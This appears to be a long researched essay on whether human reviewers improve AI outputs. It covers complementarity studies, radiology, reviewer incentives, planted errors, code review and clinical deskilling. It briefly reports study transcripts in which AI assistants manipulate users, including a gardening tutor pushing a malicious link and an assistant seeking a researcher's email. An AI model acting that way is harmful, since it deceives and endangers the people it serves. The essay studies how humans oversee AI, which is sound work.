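Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for both conditions in 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. More than 420 online participants answered them, with three to five people per question. Participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer as its final one.

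The researchers dropped one source of questions because GPT-5-mini got 98 percent of them right. They used some of the remaining questions to set rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, based on how confident each was, and tested the rules on the other 952. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9 percent right, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best rules got 69.3 percent, a gain over GPT-5-mini of about four questions, which is far too few for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

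Even perfect rules for choosing between the AI's answer and the human majority's would have raised the score to only about 78 percent. GPT-5-mini got 31 percent of questions wrong, and people got most of those wrong too. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9 percent of all questions.

The rules also captured only about a twentieth of the available gain, because confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. On the deception transcripts, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence was more informative on a wider mix of questions, but the questions where it was low were often hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it got 37.7 percent right and the human majority got 35.2 percent right.

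Xu and colleagues then gave new participants help with these hard questions. One group saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7. Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 35.2 to 38.5 percent.

Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right, where individual accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could be chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is a slightly strong word because the suggestions didn't lower average accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. But people who benefit mostly by copying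 the AI's right answers can't improve much on the AI.

Another group worked on parts of each question. GPT-5-mini split the question into smaller tasks, passed the ones it was unsure about to a person, and assembled the final answer. This helped with questions that needed several separate facts, but the final answer was wrong for all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get someone to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the transcript into ten tasks about weeds, groundcover plants and cats. None of the tasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person who would have spotted the trick had no chance to report it.

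Better rules might do more. In transcripts like the gardening one, participants tended to catch social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught technical threats, such as suspicious links. A system could send each kind of threat to whichever is better at catching it. However, the researchers noticed this pattern by reading a small number of disagreements afterwards, and they haven't tested a rule based on it.

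The participants were not professionals, which matters a lot for graduate-level chemistry or physics questions. A chemist would probably recognise some of the AI's mistakes that the participants missed. The 8.9 percent ceiling therefore applies only to these people working with this model, and it could be higher or lower in a hospital or law firm.

### A fact-checking task where people helped

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), reported a better result on a narrower task. Online participants judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

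The AI alone judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. Individual participants averaged 75.1 percent, and their majority verdict was right 80.6 percent of the time. The researchers then used the human majority verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. On those sentences, the majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. The substitution produced about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, a statistically significant improvement on the AI alone.

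The 62 percent threshold was among the best performers on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. But a range of other thresholds also worked, and the combination again beat both people alone and AI alone in a later round with more practised participants.

Jain and colleagues also tested which parts of the fact-checker's output reviewers should see. They showed different parts to separate groups and compared them with a group that had no help. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unaided individuals averaged 69.3 percent. Individuals who saw only the search results and quoted evidence averaged 73.3 percent, and no other version produced a significant improvement.

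Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict along with its evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3 percent unaided to 86 percent when the AI was right. But it made them significantly worse when the AI was wrong, so the overall effect was unclear. With evidence alone, people improved to 79.3 percent when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. A plausible reason is that a reviewer who sees only a quotation can judge it for herself, even when the AI fact-checker has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

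When the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence and again took the majority verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent from unaided participants in the first round. Some of the difference may come from practice, since people could take part in more than one round. In the later round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent across all the sentences, and seeing the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing the full output with the verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences. An organisation that tests its review screen on new staff may therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

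### Why the results differ

The human results in the table are majority votes. Its "least confident" rows cover the 122 hard test questions in one study and the 280 doubtful sentences in the other.

| | Xu and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all cases | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| People alone, all cases | 49.9% | 80.6% |
| AI where it was least confident | 37.7% | 60.5% |
| People on those same cases | 35.2% | 71.3% |
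| Best combination without AI help for people | 69.3% | 89.3% |

The important difference is in the third and fourth rows. People did better than the fact-checker on questions where its confidence was low, but they did no better than GPT-5-mini on its low-confidence questions, so handing GPT-5-mini's questions to people achieved little.

The type of question explains much of this. The fact-checking results count only two verdicts, accurate or inaccurate, so an AI whose runs are almost evenly split does little better than chance, and a person who can search the web doesn't have to be very accurate to beat it. But many of the questions GPT-5-mini was unsure about were logic puzzles or specialist problems, which a layperson can't settle with a quick search.

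The two studies found the same gain on their most similar tasks. On the 180 search questions in the test by Xu and colleagues, choosing by confidence raised accuracy from 86.7 to 88.3 percent. This matches the 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found, although here it amounts to only three questions. People can apparently still improve on a more accurate AI when they can check the answer themselves and the AI's confidence shows which answers need checking.

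### What radiologists know that the AI doesn't

Participants in both studies worked mostly from material that an AI could also read, but professionals often have facts that the AI never receives. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of such facts in a study of 227 professional radiologists. Two of the researchers also worked on the experiment with true-or-false statements.

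The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The main results concern two broad groups, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, the predictions of an AI called CheXpert, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The researchers took the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

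CheXpert was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Even so, the clinical history gave them information that CheXpert lacked. For example, a cloudy patch is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average error by a modest 4 percent. The comparison also favours readers who have the history, because the five specialists had seen it too.

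Radiologists who saw CheXpert's predictions moved their estimates towards them, but their average error didn't fall. The predictions reduced error when CheXpert rated an abnormality very unlikely, and increased it when the predicted probability was in the middle range. Cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources. It uses odds, which are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

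log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is how many times more likely CheXpert's output would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal radiologist would give her own view and the AI evidence a weight of 1 each, and count only what CheXpert adds to what she has already seen. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own view a weight (d) of 0.88 and the AI evidence a weight (b) of only 0.26. They also treated the AI evidence as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

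Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and CheXpert's output is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If this evidence is entirely new to her, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. With the estimated weights, she raises her estimate only to about 34 percent, so she trusts the AI too little. If CheXpert has merely detected the same shadow that she already took into account, she should stay at 20 percent. She still goes to about 34 percent, which means she trusts the AI too much.

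Treating the AI's evidence as independent of her own can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, which could explain why the AI's predictions sometimes did harm. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough is still better off than if she hadn't moved. If an abnormality affects 10 percent of patients and the AI gives this patient a 30 percent chance, that is a warning compared with the average patient. But if the radiologist has already put the chance at 60 percent after looking at the same X-ray, the AI's lower figure will usually be a reason to lower her estimate. If she treats it as a separate warning, she raises her estimate instead. The researchers estimate that the AI's evidence pointed the wrong way like this in 22.5 percent of assessments, and in those cases seeing it increased the average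 error.

This makes "trust the AI more" poor advice by itself. A radiologist who gave CheXpert more weight but still treated its evidence as independent would also move further in the wrong direction in those cases. She needs to judge whether the AI's output adds evidence she hasn't already counted, and a bare probability does little to help her judge that. CheXpert's output was closer to a verdict than to the quoted evidence that helped the fact-checkers, so radiologists might do better with a tool that shows the evidence it found.

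A simple statistical formula combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own estimates better than the radiologists did. The researchers scored each method by how often it would rank a random abnormal case above a random normal one. The AI, CheXpert, scored 0.85 alone. The formula, using estimates the radiologists made without seeing the AI's predictions, scored 0.88. The radiologists therefore had knowledge that could improve on an AI more accurate than they were, but they lost much of the value of that knowledge when they combined the two sources themselves. A hospital could use such a formula, though doctors might change what they report if they knew it would adjust their answers.

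Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each case, given the cost of a radiologist's time and of a missed abnormality. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see its prediction. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI would decide almost everything if a missed case cost less than $100, while radiologists would take part in about half of cases if the cost were high enough. The policy gave few cases to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, although most hospitals have that arrangement in mind when they buy such a tool.

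The radiologists' advantage also depended on CheXpert's lack of clinical histories. Its developers trained it without them because they are hard to collect in bulk for logistical and privacy reasons. A newer system that can read a patient's notes might already take the cough into account. Before relying on reviewers for information the AI lacks, a hospital should check whether it could give the AI that information.

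### Stock analysts and unusual companies

Stock analysis may be a case in which the weaker party still contributed. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared professional stock analysts with an AI that used company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. The AI predicted stock returns better than most of the analysts. It did better where there was a large amount of transparent information, while the analysts did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, as with companies in financial distress and those whose value lies largely in intangible assets such as patents and brands. Combining the two added significant value and substantially reduced extreme errors.

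If this pattern is stable, it makes it much easier to know when to give human judgment more weight. An investment firm can identify distressed companies without asking analysts to sense when the AI is wrong, so it could give human forecasts more weight for those companies. However, a gain from combining forecasts doesn't show that letting analysts overrule the AI whenever they disagree with it would work.

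The results also predate ChatGPT (Cao and colleagues first published them as a working paper in May 2021), so they don't show whether analysts know more about distressed companies than current language models do. Analysts' performance relative to the AI was already changing then. They caught up with it once "alternative data" (unconventional sources such as satellite images or card spending) became available, provided their employers had built their own AI capabilities.

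A more recent experiment, reported in *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), suggests the opposite. Researchers added human analysts to a group of AI agents that selected stocks. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much returns fluctuate. The best portfolio without the analysts had a ratio of 1.09, and the best with them had a ratio of 0.11. These two portfolios used different methods to decide how much of each stock to hold, so the analysts may not account for the whole difference, but every portfolio that included their judgment did worse than the market as a whole. The researchers suggest that the analysts overreacted in volatile markets and reversed their positions too quickly, which would have made anything they knew about the companies of little use.

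## Why do reviewers miss more errors as errors become rare?

The break-even arithmetic assumed a fixed catch rate, but a real reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improved, even if the remaining errors were no harder to spot. People are worse at noticing things they rarely see, and they have less reason to look carefully when there is usually nothing to find. These are separate problems, so a hospital that solves one may still have the other.

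### Looking for something that is rarely there

People miss a larger share of targets when those targets become rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, volunteers look for a letter T among Ls, and only one screen in ten contains a T. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear at most 10 percent of the time. It also cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. Those are the worst figures, not averages, and rarity may not fully explain them, because tumours and weapons can be hard to see even when they are common.

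In professional work, targets are often much rarer than one in ten. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that targets in airport baggage checks are also well below 1 percent. AI can make targets even rarer. If an AI flagged 90 percent of breast cancers and a radiologist read only the scans it cleared, about one in 2,500 of those scans would show cancer.

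People seem to miss more rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students took an average of 2.76 seconds to decide that a screen contained no T when Ts were rare, and 2.99 seconds when the researchers added extra screens on which Ts were common. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) also attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared on either 10 or 50 percent of trials.

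A related problem is vigilance decline: people notice less the longer they keep watch. Experiments on vigilance mostly use brief signals, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The decline is therefore probably a greater danger for a human on the loop than for a radiologist, because the human on the loop may have only a moment to notice an AI agent's mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to leave people with this kind of monitoring.

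Making reviewers slow down may not help much. Becker and colleagues list several failed remedies, including a forced delay before people could answer and live feedback on which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. Results are mixed on whether having two people search the same image reduces the effect.

These experiments tested people searching images without an AI, so applying the results to errors in an AI's work is an inference. The experiment with true-or-false statements gives more direct evidence on effort. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. That can be sensible, because a confident AI is usually right, but it also means that people check the AI's confident mistakes least carefully.

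### What it costs to keep someone looking

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon study an incentive problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer an AI's errors are, the more a firm has to pay to keep a reviewer attentive. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may therefore rationally delay adopting a better AI, let it run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged. It may do so even when a good AI with careful review would give the best results.

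Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the argument. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it:

accuracy after review = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

Here q(e) is the catch rate, which now depends on effort. The reviewer in this model never changes a right answer, so there is no false override rate and review can't lower accuracy. The model therefore explains why people might stop checking, but it can't be used to judge whether checking is worthwhile.

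The firm can't see effort, so suppose it pays an amount R for each correct final answer. A little more effort raises her expected pay by R × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is how quickly her catch rate rises with effort. It also costs her c′(e), the extra cost of that effort. She stops where the two are equal:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

If p falls tenfold, R has to rise tenfold to keep her effort the same. For illustration, Yin and colleagues set q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If those costs are in dollars and the firm wants her to catch 80 percent of errors, her effort costs her 32 cents per case and R has to be 0.8/p.

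| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer | Average pay per case | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 | 80 | $98 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | 8 | $9,980 |

The dollar amounts depend on the invented cost of effort, but the tenfold rise in pay doesn't. The pay per error caught rises about a hundredfold, because the firm pays ten times as much and gets a tenth as many corrections. Yin and colleagues prove that when reviewers are indifferent to risk, any scheme in which pay is linear in accuracy costs at least a constant divided by p. Checking only a random sample of answers doesn't avoid this minimum, because the reviewer is then less likely to earn the reward on each case.

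They also prove a weaker result for more complicated schemes, such as bonuses for high overall accuracy. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the minimum payment grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). It doubles when the error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent, instead of rising tenfold, but still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

However, the proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every value of p. A firm that knows its AI's error rate can do better in theory. At an error rate of 1 percent, it could pay about $98 for each batch of 100 cases with no wrong answers, and nothing for other batches. A careless check of any case would put the whole bonus at risk, so the same reviewer would still choose to catch 80 percent of errors, and the firm would pay an average of about 80 cents per case. But somebody would have to verify all 100 answers, and the reviewer would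 lose the bonus on almost one batch in five despite her care. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the firm would need batches of about 1,000 cases to keep the cost down.

The model also rules out negative pay, but professionals can lose money, or even a licence, over a mistake. An $80 penalty for each missed error would produce the same effort at an error rate of 1 percent, and it would cost the reviewer only 16 cents per case on average. A penalty motivates her only if she expects someone to find the error and trace it to her.

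Higher pay may not solve the perceptual problem either. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, but that a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI also did no better when offered cash bonuses for accuracy.

### Planting errors on purpose

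Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the AI's outputs and paying a bonus for each one that the reviewer corrects. If a share s of cases contains a planted error and the bonus is b, she chooses her effort so that:

s × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. With the same illustrative costs, a firm that plants errors in 5 percent of cases needs a $16 bonus to get an 80 percent catch rate. This costs an average of 64 cents per case, whether the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time or 1 percent.

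Planted errors may help with perception as well. Becker and colleagues tested 102 students on 250 screens, 10 percent of which contained a T. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra screens that each contained a T, and pointed it out after the student had answered. Students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens when the extra ones were present. Later experiments suggested that the extra screens helped by making Ts seem more common, not through feedback alone.

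Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener straight away if she has spotted it. Supervisors monitor screeners' results and send them for retraining if they fall below a standard.

The best reason to plant errors may be to monitor reviewers, because when a tired reviewer misses more errors, ordinary records can make it look as though the AI has improved. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, the log shows 20 errors instead of 40, and a manager may conclude that the AI got better. With planted errors, the manager knows the total and can see that the reviewer is catching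 a smaller share.

Planted errors work only if they resemble the AI's own. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two letters, people improved more at finding the letter that had appeared more often on the extra screens. A reviewer who practises on planted arithmetic slips may therefore get no better at noticing invented quotations. If she can tell which errors are planted, she can also save her effort for those. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which look natural because they are real. But the supply is limited, and a newer version of the AI may make different mistakes.

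Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. With errors planted in 5 percent of cases and an AI error rate of 1 percent, a reviewer would meet about 50 planted errors in every 1,000 cases and fewer than 10 real ones. Planting fewer leaves more time for real work but requires a larger bonus for each catch. In a clinic, somebody also has to make sure no planted error reaches a patient.

A bigger worry is that reviewers will start seeing errors that aren't there. The bonus rewards a reviewer for catching planted errors but doesn't penalize her for overriding right answers. The model leaves out these false overrides, so it can't show the problem. Suppose an AI is right in 99 percent of 10,000 cases, and planting errors raises the reviewer's catch rate from 40 to 60 percent but her false override rate from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. She now fixes 60 errors instead of 40, but she overrides about 50 right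 answers instead of 20, so the net benefit of her review falls by half.

The evidence on whether planting errors leads to more false alarms is mixed. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent in the experiment with the scattered screens, but in an earlier experiment that used bursts of frequent targets, participants found more rare targets and also raised more false alarms. An organisation that plants errors should also audit some answers it knows are right and reward reviewers for leaving them alone. Yin and colleagues estimate that their scheme could cut the budget for some data-labelling work by 70 to 80 percent, but they tested it only on simulated workers who behaved as the model assumes.

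### Careful, confident and wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people who knew at least basic Python reviewed an AI agent's code. Each person did six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

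Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was about as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it, so reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of whether their review worked.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work couldn't have exposed the defect. One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 tasks, and in 5 of those they saw it but didn't realise what it meant.

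A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose code had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect is real, it would make a very accurate AI's errors harder to catch, because a long run of correct outputs would nearly always come before the next error.

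But the samples were tiny, since the 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. If those six had fixed three more defects, their rate would have been 36 percent, close to the 39 percent for all silent defects. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the defects varied a lot in difficulty. Across all tasks, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it should be tested in a larger experiment before anyone designs a workflow around it.

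The study also didn't test rare errors, since four of the six tasks began with faulty code. Participants still missed most of the silent defects, so rarity can't be the only reason reviewers fail. They did better after seeing how their first three solutions turned out, fixing 18 of 35 silent defects compared with 10 of 36 before. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

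### Did the recruiters fall asleep?

A popular story about careless reviewers comes from an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, and could score their assessments because the data came from an international skills test. He gave some recruiters no AI and told others that their AI was right about 75 percent or about 85 percent of the time. In his book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, followed the AI blindly and made worse decisions than the other recruiters. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

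Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, challenges this account. By his reading of the results in Dell'Acqua's working paper, recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the stronger one, so the two AI groups were only one percentage point apart. The difference between them just reached significance on another measure, based on how confident recruiters were in each decision.

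Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. For example, recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so nobody can tell which difference mattered. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

Collins objects that recruiters who had the 85 percent accurate AI could have scored 85 percent by accepting every recommendation, but they scored more than 10 points lower. Since each decision was whether or not to interview someone, they must have rejected the AI's advice in at least a tenth of cases, so they can't have followed it blindly. They lost accuracy by overruling the AI too often, even if they were also working less hard. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

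In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes the same pattern in other work, including baggage-screening experiments in which both novices and experts were often less accurate with AI help than the AI was alone. The article draws on a 2025 IEEE paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on why people often perform suboptimally with highly reliable decision support. The article suggests that, besides algorithm aversion, people overrule a good system because they feel a need to contribute and underestimate its accuracy even after seeing the statistics.

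None of those tendencies depends on the AI making many mistakes. So as an AI improves, a reviewer's catch rate could fall while her false override rate stays about the same. Review would then be worse than the break-even arithmetic predicts.

In-Mind suggests that systems should tell users which kinds of cases they handle badly. Bastani and Cachon reach a similar conclusion by considering incentives, favouring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. A reviewer who works only on the tasks the AI does badly sees errors often enough to keep looking for them.

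## Does relying on AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error if she no longer knows how to do the work herself. The *JAMA* essay gives this loss of skill, called deskilling, as one reason doctors may worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. According to Medical Economics, its main example is endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. People worried about deskilling long before that example, and the evidence for it is more mixed than the essay implies.

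### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, which usually includes watching the automatic controller and taking over when it fails.

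Taking over from an automatic system needs more skill than routine work. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly. Novices overshoot and then overcorrect, so the process swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own correction.

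Operators have to take over from automation when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that the person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made them less skilled and the emergency keeps them busier. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but operators responding to an alarm don't have that time.

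Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow in the time available, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge also argued that the knowledge needed to diagnose unusual faults develops only through use and feedback. That applies to doctors reviewing diagnoses too, although they usually have more time than plant operators and don't need manual control skills. She gave no figures for how fast this knowledge fades. Automation doesn't always leave people less prepared, however. In one study she cites, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot gave them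 time to think.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Sánchez reviewed the research on clinical reasoning and found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. That study was of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They switched it on only on randomly chosen days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The study excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow for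 doctors getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before their centres introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The rate fell at all four centres, by 6.0 percentage points overall (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI explained part of it.

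The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the result. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors had hurried. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck.

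*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop proportionally similar to that in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

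Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients when the AI was on, which is lower than their rate without any AI a few months earlier, although the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. The AI may have only partly made up for a large drop in the doctors' own performance. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen even if no doctor had lost any skill.

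Even if AI caused the fall, it may not have been deskilling. These doctors averaged more than 27 years of experience and still did 648 examinations without AI in the later period. To discount other trends over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, three months of AI were unlikely to wear those skills away. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI, and cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse of attention is also bad for patients, but a doctor can presumably recover from it faster than from a lost skill.

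### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any loss of skill lasts. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

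| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later | Still using AI for other patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | No |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | No |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided detection rate changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, however, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

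In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI, which suggests that continued use of AI isn't enough to cause a decline. But as Pedersen and colleagues caution, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, and that could have hidden a loss.

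AI may therefore make experienced doctors less attentive when they work without it, but these studies don't show that it destroys their skill.

### Never learning the skill

A trainee who learns with AI may never acquire the skill needed to check it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses terms from Berzin and Topol for this and related dangers. Deskilling is the erosion of a skill someone already has. "Never-skilling" is the failure to develop a skill because AI does the mental work that would have built it. "Mis-skilling" is absorbing the AI's mistakes as if they were correct.

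Deskilling is easier to notice and repair than a failure to learn the skill in the first place. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that deskilling shows up as a decline on assessments a person used to pass, and that the remedy in principle is to bring back the missing practice. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier unassisted score for comparison, and her assisted work may look excellent. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's scores with AI help led to overestimates of how well they would do without it.

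Never-skilling is also the larger long-term question, because today's experienced reviewers mostly learned their work before they had AI. Bainbridge saw the same problem in automated plants, which relied on former manual operators whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have. When today's reviewers retire, their replacements will have trained with AI, and some may never have done the routine work that juniors used to learn from.

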